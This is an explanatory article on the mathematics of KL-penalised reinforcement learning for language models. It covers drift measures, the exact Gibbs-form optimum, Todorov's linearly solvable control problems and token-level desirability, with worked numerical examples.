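# What KL-regularized control theory guarantees about how far aligned language models drift from their reference model

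## Reference models, KL penalties and how drift is measured

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it to predict existing writing. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the network so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To limit how far this training changes the model, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model departs from a frozen earlier copy of itself. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

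By the mid-2000s, control theorists had worked out how to maximise a reward minus a KL penalty, for reasons unrelated to language. The problem has an exact solution with provable limits on how far it can be from the starting point, but a real language model only approximates that solution.

### A language model as a policy

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, the model draws a first token at random from its probabilities, appends it, draws a second token in the light of everything so far, and goes on until it draws an end marker or reaches a limit of T tokens. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the rule that gives the probabilities is the policy, π. The probability of a whole response y is a product:

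π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

When a language model generates text, the next state is the existing text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the policy, unlike in robotics, where a robot's next position depends partly on chance. The entire response can therefore be treated as one action. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the standard reading, in which each prompt gets one response and one reward, usually with no discount on later tokens.

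The reward r(x, y) is a score for the finished response, assumed here to lie between 0 and R. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four responses and trained a network to score the chosen one highest. For mathematics or programming tasks, a program can often check the answer instead and return a reward of 0 or 1.

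The frozen copy is the reference policy, π_ref. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is often the model that developers have already fine-tuned on curated example answers. Lambert adds that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Measured drift therefore depends on which reference the developer chooses. A developer who restarts training with the latest checkpoint as the reference resets the measured drift to zero, however far the model has already moved from the original.

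Training then aims to maximise the regularized objective

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π[r] is the average reward of responses that π writes. With several prompts, J is an average over them as well. The penalty strength β is a price, the amount of reward that one unit of drift costs, and it means nothing apart from the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's own responses and set β to 0.1 for one summarisation task. At that price, one more unit of drift is worth having only if it raises the average reward by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Notation varies: *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes the coefficient as 1/β, so that a large β there means a weak penalty.

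### Why the penalty is there

Developers penalize KL divergence from the reference model mostly because they don't fully trust the reward. A reward model learns from judgments about responses that resemble the reference policy's, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one purpose of the KL term. Another was to keep story continuations coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid. When they removed the penalty, the model continued story openings with strings of repeated words such as "These These These" and "easily easily".

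A bug in the same project showed that a model can stay close enough to its reference to write fluently and still produce bad content. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The model kept writing natural language while optimizing for the lowest human ratings. Labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else.

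The penalty also protects what the model already knows. When β = 0, the objective does not depend on the starting model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training.

These reasons are weaker when a program can check the answer. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that a penalty meant to guard against errors in a learned reward may then be unnecessary and may restrict the policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the useful penalty strength varies by domain and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets β to 0 in its experiments.

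*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that the effect of the KL penalty varied greatly between tasks. The experiments trained a small model with β between 0.001 and 0.3 and compared the penalty with rehearsing correct solutions found earlier in training. On a planning task, β = 0.3 kept the diversity of solutions near its initial level (a score of 0.931, compared with 0.91 before training), and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than with rehearsal. On a mathematical task, the same β cut that success rate to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for rehearsal. The penalty is not universal in current practice, though Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026. The theory of the penalised objective implies nothing about drift when β is zero.

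### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions P and Q over responses,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and after training the policy gives each 0.5. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A response with a log-ratio of one nat is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

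KL(π_ref‖π), with the two distributions swapped, is 0.368 nats. If the policy stops writing A, KL(π‖π_ref) is only ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. The proof in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this behaviour. With correct and incorrect as the two outcomes, KL(π_ref‖π) diverges as the policy's chance of a correct answer approaches either 0 or 1. KL(π‖π_ref) can also be infinite, if the policy gives any probability to an output to which the reference gives probability zero.

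RLHF normally penalises KL(π‖π_ref), known as the reverse KL, partly for convenience. As *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the reverse KL can be estimated from the policy's own responses, which reinforcement learning generates anyway, whereas the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), needs samples from the reference model. There is also some evidence that the reverse KL performs better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the reverse KL did better at mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept the output more random than was useful for the task.

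KL(π‖π_ref) heavily penalizes a policy for adding behaviour that is rare under the reference model, but only lightly for losing behaviour the reference had. If a policy abandons a set of responses with total reference probability m and rescales the rest, it drifts by −ln(1 − m) nats. For example, a policy that drops half of the reference's responses, measured by probability, drifts by only 0.69 nats.

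### From single tokens to whole responses

Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum:

ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σ_t ln( π(y_t | x, y_{<t}) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_{<t}) )

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. Averaging both sides over responses that the policy writes gives the chain rule: the KL of the whole response equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs, each of which compares the two models' next-token probabilities after the same partial text. The version in *Advantage Matching* (2026) carries a discount factor that can shrink the later terms; the sum equals the KL of the response only when that factor is 1.

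Because the partial texts come from the policy, two models that agree closely on ordinary prose may still show a large drift if the policy tends to produce text where they disagree. Drift also adds up over tokens, so a drift figure is hard to interpret without the response length. At 0.01 nats per token, no single token looks unusual, but the total over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model for cheerful story continuations to a drift of 10 nats, but its continuations were 24 tokens long, so the drift was about 0.42 nats per token.

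### Total variation and the probability ratio

KL is an average of log-ratios, and an average is rarely what one wants to know. The practical question is usually about an event, meaning some set of responses: how much more often will the model insult the user? Total variation (TV) answers it directly. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality ties it to drift:

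TV(π, π_ref) ≤ √( KL(π‖π_ref) / 2 )

With a drift of 0.02 nats, no event's probability can have changed by more than 0.1. At 2 nats this limit reaches 1, so it no longer rules anything out. Even a sharper inequality would not give a useful limit at 10 nats. If the reference gives an event probability e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, and a policy writes only responses from that event, keeping their relative probabilities, the drift is exactly 10 nats and the event's probability has risen to 1. A response of 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each also totals 10 nats, so it is already outside the range where KL alone limits what the model does.

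A third, stricter measure is M, the maximum of the probability ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses y. Every event is at most M times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so a one-in-a-million event becomes at most an M-in-a-million event. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of the log ratio under π, so it is at most ln M. A bound on M thus implies a bound on KL, which implies a bound on total variation. The reverse implications fail, as examples with two outcomes show.

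| Reference probability of A | Policy probability of A | KL(π‖π_ref), nats | KL(π_ref‖π), nats | Total variation | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.105 | infinite | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

If A is a set of instructions for something dangerous, the last row is the most worrying of the three, even though it has the smallest drift and the smallest total variation. The middle row shows that the maximum ratio limits how much likelier a response can become but not how much rarer, so a model can lose a behaviour entirely while the ratio never exceeds 1.11.

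### From control theory to RLHF

KL penalties were first used in control theory as a cost of effort. Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, considered a system that moves at random between states and a controller that can rescale the transition probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled behaviour. Transitions with probability zero stay at zero. With this cost, the normally intractable equation for the best policy becomes linear after an exponential change of variable. Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, had found a similar transformation for noisy systems in continuous time, where one can compute the solution by averaging over random paths. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits Theodorou and Todorov with connecting the two approaches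 in 2012.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) extended the KL penalty to generated sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, froze a copy, and used reinforcement learning to reward the rules of music theory while penalising KL divergence from the copy. They did the same for strings that encode molecules. Earlier work had used the pretrained network only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues, citing this work, applied the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a reward learned from people. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the same penalised objective the mathematical core of the RLHF pipeline behind instruction-following models.

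The KL penalty has the same formula in language model training as in control theory, but its meaning is different. It now represents doubts about the reward rather than control effort, since a language model spends no effort in preferring one token to another. Developers tune the penalty's weight, β.

The theorems do not depend on that interpretation, but which of them apply depends on the policy. Pinsker's inequality holds for any two distributions, so it can be used to bound a trained network's drift once the KL has been measured. Predictions of drift from β and the reward concern the exact optimum π*, the policy that maximises J over all distributions, which is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). Ziegler and colleagues compared small trained models with an estimate of π* and found a significant gap after two million training episodes, though longer training largely closed it. The reference,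 the reward and β completely determine the drift of π*, but they found that training runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different drifts, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target drift.

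## The exact optimum for a single choice

Hold the prompt fixed and treat a whole response as one choice among all the responses that the reference policy could write. The policy that maximises the regularized objective J is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Each response starts from its reference probability and gains a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The constant Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's own responses, rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It cancels when one compares two responses y and y′:

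π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β )

If one response's reward is β higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is therefore e ≈ 2.72 times the ratio under the reference. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, and neither does multiplying the rewards and β by the same positive number.

Physicists call this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it through control theory and reinforcement learning and concludes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

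### Deriving the optimum

One can find π* with Lagrange multipliers, by setting the derivative of J to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. That method locates the best policy but gives no information about the others. A different derivation rewrites J for every policy at once. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, used it for control problems, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it for language models. It begins by moving the reward inside the logarithm:

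J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ] = −β Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The last sum looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets add up to Z instead of 1. Dividing them by Z turns them into a proper distribution, which is π*, and leaves a constant outside the sum:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π. It lowers J for every policy except π* itself, so π* is the one and only maximum. As Dymetman points out, the proof needs no calculus. Two identities follow:

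J(π*) = β ln Z

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

The left side of the lower identity is the optimality gap, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible value of J. Dividing this gap by β gives the policy's KL divergence from the optimum, π*. This holds for any policy, including a half-trained network. A gap of 0.01 is a divergence of 0.1 nats if β = 0.1, but 10 nats if β = 0.001, and at 10 nats the two policies may have almost nothing in common. With a weak penalty, then, a policy can score almost perfectly on J and still be far from π*. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the same identity for long sequences of decisions, with a KL divergence between whole trajectories.

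The derivation requires Z to be finite, which it always is when rewards are at most R. The policy must also give zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference, since otherwise J is minus infinity, as *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes. With several prompts, each has its own Z and optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this to solve the problem one prompt at a time, which is valid as long as the policy for one prompt does not restrict the policy for another.

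### Todorov's coin

Todorov illustrated the trade-off with a coin. Left alone, the coin is fair. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing, and a controller may bias the coin at a price equal to the KL divergence from fairness, so β = 1. Taking the reward to be minus the cost,

Z = 0.5 · e⁻¹ + 0.5 · e⁰ = 0.684

π*(heads) = 0.5 · e⁻¹ / 0.684 = 0.27

Each row below is a possible bias. The last column is the difference between J and its maximum. Computing KL(π‖π*) directly gives the same numbers.

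| Probability of heads | Expected cost | Drift from the fair coin, nats | J | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.500 | 0.120 |
| 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.111 | −0.380 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.368 | −0.468 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.313 |

Ruling out heads altogether is the worst of the four options. If the controller instead allows heads with probability 0.01, the expected cost rises by 0.01, while the drift falls by 0.056 nats. Giving an excluded outcome a small enough probability always reduces the KL penalty by more than it reduces the expected reward, provided the outcome's reward is finite. This is why the optimum is random in general. The formula also shows this, since it multiplies each reference probability by a positive number and so never produces a zero.

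For a language model, this means the exact optimum keeps every behaviour of the reference at some nonzero probability. Giving insults a low but finite reward makes them rarer by a finite factor. A KL-penalised reward rules them out entirely only if the reward for an insult is minus infinity or the reference already gives insults probability zero.

### Strong and weak penalties

When β is very large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every response, so π* is close to the reference policy. At β = 10, the optimal coin lands heads 47.5% of the time.

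As β shrinks towards zero, the reward differences matter more. At β = 0.1, the coin lands heads about once in 22,000 tosses. If a single response has the highest reward, its probability tends to 1, a limit that *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives for image generators. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that such a collapse would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because people do not want a language model that writes only one text, however good it is.

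Many responses often share the top score, as when a program marks answers right or wrong. In that case π* tends to the reference policy restricted to the best responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with five responses, the first three correct. Their probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 under the reference policy, and 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0 under π* in the limit.

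Setting β to zero does not have this effect, because the objective is then the average reward alone. Every policy that writes only correct answers gets the maximum, whether it keeps all three or always repeats one. Any positive β, however small, breaks the tie in favour of the reference's proportions. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, observed this in a toy problem with 100 actions, where two separate blocks of 25 earned a reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, kept both blocks in use at every positive β they tried. The alternative they tested, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, ended up in a single block at every β. Its optimum weights correct answers by their resemblance to the sampled demonstrations, so it does not preserve the reference's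 proportions. However, a problem this small is close to the exact setting, so these results are only weak evidence about whether a large network would preserve the proportions.

How far a given β moves the optimum also depends on the reference. With rewards of 0 and 1, if the reference answers correctly with probability A, then π* answers correctly with probability

A e^{1/β} / (1 − A + A e^{1/β})

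For π* to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.228 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and about 0.455 if it is right half the time. A reference that is already right 90% of the time needs no training, which corresponds to an infinite β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends choosing the target accuracy and calculating β from an estimate of A. Using the same β in two experiments with different starting models does not make the optimization equally strong.

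### Reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and then normalises. Korbak and colleagues treat it as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior.

exp(r/β) is a valid probability only if the reward is zero or negative. If rewards lie between 0 and R, we can subtract R from all of them, since a constant does not affect the optimum. Now imagine a judge who approves response y with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β). π* is the distribution of the reference's responses given that the judge approves. In the coin example, the judge approves every tail and 37% of heads. Out of 1,000 tosses, about 500 are approved tails and 184 are approved heads, so the share of heads among approved tosses is 184/684, or 0.27, as before. In an example from Korbak and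 colleagues, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. The judge then approves each text with the probability that it is inoffensive, and π* is the reference policy conditioned on being inoffensive.

In this reading, training a network on J is variational inference, the standard technique of approximating an intractable posterior with the closest member of a tractable family. J(π)/β is a lower bound on ln Z, with equality only at π*. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term, whereas methods that minimise a different divergence from a target distribution work well and are not reinforcement learning.

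Maximising J and minimising KL(π‖π*) are the same problem, so no experiment on J can favour one description over the other, which weakens that argument as a claim about J itself. The Bayesian description is useful mainly because it separates two ways to fail. The target π* may be wrong because the reward does not capture what people want, or the network may approximate the right target badly.

The Bayesian analogy is also inexact about β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose fixes the strength of the evidence, but here a developer sets that strength by choosing β. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if the same evidence had been observed twice. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings.

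Todorov had already described the same duality in control, with the system's uncontrolled motion as the prior. Liu explains that the duality needs care when the environment is random, because conditioning on success then also conditions on good luck. The exact posterior changes the probabilities of outside events as well as those of the choices, so a policy based on it takes too many risks. A language model writing alone has no such outside events, so its posterior and its optimal policy are the same.

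### A penalty or a cap

Instead of charging for drift, a developer could forbid it beyond some limit Δ, and maximise the average reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ. The solution belongs to the same family. Suppose that β is the penalty strength at which π* drifts by exactly Δ. Then for any policy π within the cap,

E_π[r] = J(π) + β KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ J(π*) + βΔ = E_π*[r]

and no permitted policy earns more than π*. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reaches the same answer by the Lagrangian route, in which β is the multiplier attached to the cap. It measures how much average reward one more nat of permitted drift would buy. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) applies the result to sequences in which each token depends on the one before.

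The equivalence fails if the cap is too large. In the example with five responses, a policy that writes only correct answers, in the reference's proportions, has a KL divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the reference. A cap of 1 nat exceeds this, so the multiplier is zero and several policies within the cap achieve the maximum reward.

Sweeping β from large to small traces the best achievable trade-off between reward and drift, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) observes. Dymetman's identity gives the price of being off that curve. If π earns the same average reward as π*, then

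KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π*)

so the last term is drift that buys nothing. The same holds in the limit of small β. A policy that always writes the first correct response, which has reference probability 0.10, drifts by ln 10 = 2.30 nats. It is no more accurate than the policy that drifts by 0.69, and the other 1.61 nats are waste.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

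r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

Conversely, any policy π that gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the reference does is the exact optimum for the reward β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c, where c is any constant, as substituting this reward into the formula shows. Rafailov and colleagues call this the reward that the language model implicitly defines. It is unique up to the constant, which may differ between prompts. The constant cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt, so their method, direct preference optimization, can fit the policy to human preferences without training a separate reward model.

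The implicit reward need not resemble anything a developer intended. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) adds that the implicit reward changes with the policy during training, so the correspondence does not mean that training has maximised any fixed score. One also cannot infer β from a finished policy, because for every positive β there is a reward that makes the policy optimal.

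The earlier policy, whose rate of dangerous instructions rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, is the exact optimum for a reward that scores those instructions 9.22β above everything else. With β = 0.1, this bonus is 0.92, which fits within a reward scale from 0 to 1. A policy that gives dangerous instructions half the time is also an exact optimum, for a bonus of 13.8β, or 1.38 at the same β.

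A policy can therefore be the exact optimum of some KL-penalised objective however far it has drifted from the reference. We can bound the drift only if we know the range of the reward. If a policy's log-ratios ln(π/π_ref) span s nats from lowest to highest, any reward for which it is optimal must span βs. So if rewards are confined to [0, R], the log-ratios of an exact optimum can span at most R/β. At β = 0.1 and R = 1, that is 10 nats. This rules out the policy that gives dangerous instructions half the time, but not the one that gives them once in a hundred times.

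## Linearly solvable decision processes and the desirability function

The formula for π* gives the probability of each complete response, but a language model generates a response one token at a time. Following π* therefore requires a value for each possible next token that accounts for every way the response could continue. Todorov solved this problem for controlled systems in general, and plain text generation fits his assumptions exactly.

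### Todorov's construction

A Markov decision process is a system that moves from state to state while a controller influences the moves and incurs costs. Normally the controller picks an action from a list, such as "left" or "right", and each action determines the probabilities of the next states. Finding the best action means comparing all of them in every state. Todorov instead let the controller set the next-state probabilities directly.

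Left alone, the system moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′ | x), which he calls the passive dynamics. In a maze, this could be a random walk between neighbouring squares. The controller may replace p with any distribution u(x′ | x), as long as it gives no probability to moves that are impossible under p, so it cannot jump straight to the exit. Each step costs

q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) )

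where q(x) is the cost of being in state x. Todorov's 2006 paper interprets the second term as a payment. Before each move the controller names a price for every possible next state, equal to ln(u/p), and it then pays the price of the state that comes up. The KL divergence is the payment it expects to make.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into one step and everything after it:

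v(x) = min_u { q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ) + Σ_x′ u(x′|x) v(x′) }

The part that depends on u is Σ u ln( u / [p e^{−v}] ). As in the derivation of π*, this looks like a KL divergence except that the terms in square brackets do not add up to 1, and the remedy is the same. Define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where future costs are low, and divide by the normaliser G(x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′). The minimum over u is then −ln G(x), and the controller reaches it with

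u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G(x)

Putting this minimum back into the Bellman equation gives v(x) = q(x) − ln G(x). Taking exponentials of both sides turns it into

z(x) = e^{−q(x)} Σ_x′ p(x′|x) z(x′)

The new equation is linear because the unknown z is only multiplied by known numbers and added up, whereas the original equation had the unknown v inside a minimisation. Todorov's supplementary notes give the matrix form, z = QPz, where P holds the passive probabilities and Q is a diagonal matrix of the factors e^{−q}. When the number of steps is fixed, the equation becomes z_t = QP z_{t+1}, which can be solved backwards from the last step. Discounting later costs by a factor α breaks the linearity because it raises z on the right-hand side to the power α. RLHF usually has no discount, so it avoids this problem.

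Linearity saves a lot of computation. Policy iteration, a standard method, repeatedly solves a linear system to evaluate the current policy and then improves that policy. Todorov's method solves only one such system. On a simulated task of parking a car on a hill, it was about ten times faster than policy iteration. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, it found shortest-path lengths about five times faster than dynamic programming.

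### Desirability of an unfinished text

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the passive dynamics are the reference policy. The state cost is zero until the response ends, and a finished response y then costs −r(y)/β. Dividing the reward by β sets the price of one nat to 1, as in Todorov's problem. The linear equation becomes

z(prefix) = Σ_token π_ref(token | prefix) · z(prefix + token)

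with z(y) = exp(r(y)/β) for finished responses. Each desirability is the average of the desirabilities one token later. Replacing those with averages of their own, and so on to the end of the text, gives

z(prefix) = E_ref[ exp(r/β) | prefix ]

and the optimal controller becomes a rule for choosing tokens:

π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · z(prefix + token) / z(prefix)

Multiplying these probabilities along a response cancels every intermediate z and leaves π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / z(start). This is the earlier formula for π*, with z(start) equal to Z, so a model that follows the token rule samples from π* exactly. As *PITA* (2025) also notes, the optimal values in a deterministic process have a simple form in terms of the rewards of the reference policy's continuations. These values can therefore be evaluated without first finding the optimal policy.

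Todorov's method requires a controller that can freely set the probabilities of next states. A language model meets this requirement because the chosen token alone determines the next text, and different tokens lead to different texts, so choosing token probabilities is the same as choosing next-state probabilities. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) lists deterministic transitions as an assumption and notes that plain text generation satisfies it. Todorov considered the requirement a more significant limitation of his framework than the KL cost, but it does not restrict plain text generation.

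The rule can also be written in terms of logits, the raw token scores that a language model exponentiates and normalises to get probabilities. *Spectral Souping* (2026) observes that the optimal logits are the reference's logits plus a value for each token. In the present notation, that value is ln z(prefix + token).

β ln z(prefix) is the highest J attainable from that prefix onwards. It lies between the reference policy's average reward from there and the highest reward that policy could reach. It is near the average when β is large and near the maximum when β is small. Each token's log-ratio under π* is the change in this value divided by β, so a token that leaves the value unchanged has the same probability under π* as under the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives this log-ratio relation for the reward attributed to each step.

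π* also prefers prefixes from which success is easy. With rewards of 0 and 1,

z(prefix) = 1 + p (e^{1/β} − 1)

where p is the probability that the reference policy finishes correctly from that prefix. Suppose β = 0.1 and compare an opening with p = 0.5 to one with p = 0.001. A correct answer is possible after either, but z is about 11,000 for the first and 23 for the second. If the reference is equally likely to write either opening, π* is about 480 times as likely to write the first. Todorov saw the same effect in route finding. Where any route would do, the optimal controller left the random walk alone and paid nothing, while a state that required steering cost an extra 0.6.

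The KL penalty for steering a model is largest where the reference is confident in a different token. Making a token nearly certain incurs a penalty of about 0.69 nats if the reference gives it probability 0.5, and about 13.8 nats if the reference gives it probability one in a million. Todorov mentions a similar drawback in physical systems, where the penalty for control is large when there is little noise.

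The problem is still large, even though it is linear. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, and every prefix has its own z. In practice, one must estimate z by sampling or with a trained network, and both introduce errors.

### A tree with two letters

In a very small case one can compute everything by hand. Let the vocabulary be the letters a and b, let responses have two letters, and let the reference policy choose each letter with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for "ab" and 0 for the other three responses, and β = 0.5. The finished response "ab" therefore has desirability e² = 7.39, and the others have desirability 1. Averaging backwards gives

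z(a) = (7.39 + 1)/2 = 4.19

z(b) = (1 + 1)/2 = 1

z(start) = (4.19 + 1)/2 = 2.60

| Text so far | Reference probability | z | β ln z | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 2.60 | 0.48 | 1 |
| a | 0.5 | 4.19 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| ab | 0.25 | 7.39 | 1 | 0.71 |
| aa | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| ba | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| bb | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The first letter is "a" with probability 0.5 × 4.19/2.60 = 0.81, although writing "a" earns no reward in itself. After an "a", the second letter is "b" with probability 0.5 × 7.39/4.19 = 0.88. If the first letter is "b", the reward can no longer be earned, and π* gives each letter probability 0.5, like the reference.

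The total drift is 0.47 nats. The first letter accounts for 0.20 of it, which is the KL divergence between probabilities (0.81, 0.19) and (0.5, 0.5). The second letter adds 0.33 nats after an "a" and nothing after a "b", so on average it contributes 0.81 × 0.33 = 0.26. These figures don't match exactly because of rounding.

A policy that reacted only to immediate rewards would leave the first letter at 50–50, adjust the second as π* does, and write "ab" 44% of the time. Its optimality gap would be 0.12, which corresponds to a divergence of 0.24 nats from π*, all from the first letter.

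A more sensible shortcut multiplies each token's probability by exp(A/β), where the advantage A is the average reward the reference would earn after that token minus the average before it. This shortcut averages the rewards themselves, whereas z averages their exponentials. On the tree it gives "a" a probability of 0.73 and "ab" a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.81 and 0.71 under π*, and its optimality gap is small, at 0.009. Zhang shows that token rules of this kind multiply to the optimal distribution over whole responses only when their accumulated normalising constants are the same for every response. Using optimal values instead of advantages gives the right answer in general.

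### A reference with a short memory

The recursion becomes a matrix calculation when the reference policy looks back only a fixed number of tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* models the reference as a Markov chain with transition matrix P and assumes that the reward is a sum of terms r_ij, one for each pair of adjacent states i and j. The states can be single tokens or short contexts. In the notation used here, let

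G_ij = P_ij exp(r_ij/β)

and let h_n be the vector of desirabilities with n steps to go. It starts as a vector of ones, since nothing remains to be earned after the last step, and each earlier step multiplies it by G:

h_0 = (1, …, 1), h_{n+1} = G h_n

With n steps left, the optimal policy moves from i to j with probability G_ij h_{n−1}(j) / h_n(i). The policy therefore changes with n, even though the matrix G and the reference stay the same.

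The two-letter tree is an instance of this. Let every "a" followed immediately by "b" earn 1, and suppose the text starts just after a "b". Then

G = [ 0.5 3.69 ; 0.5 0.5 ]

where the first row and column stand for "a", the second for "b", and 3.69 is 0.5e². Multiplying a vector of ones by G gives (4.19, 1), the desirabilities of "a" and "b" in the tree. The next multiplication gives 2.60 for "b", which matches z(start).

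*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that in long texts, the optimal transition probabilities far from the end converge to G_ij h(j) / (λ h(i)), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and h is the corresponding eigenvector. The proof assumes that the reference chain can eventually reach every state from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. In the two-letter example, λ = (1 + e)/2 = 1.86 and h is proportional to (e, 1). The optimal policy then switches letters with probability 0.73 in either direction, although only the switch from "a" to "b" earns a reward. These probabilities change near the end of the text. On the last letter, π* writes "b" with probability 0.88 after "a" but only 0.5 after "b", because a final "a" can't be followed by a rewarded "b".

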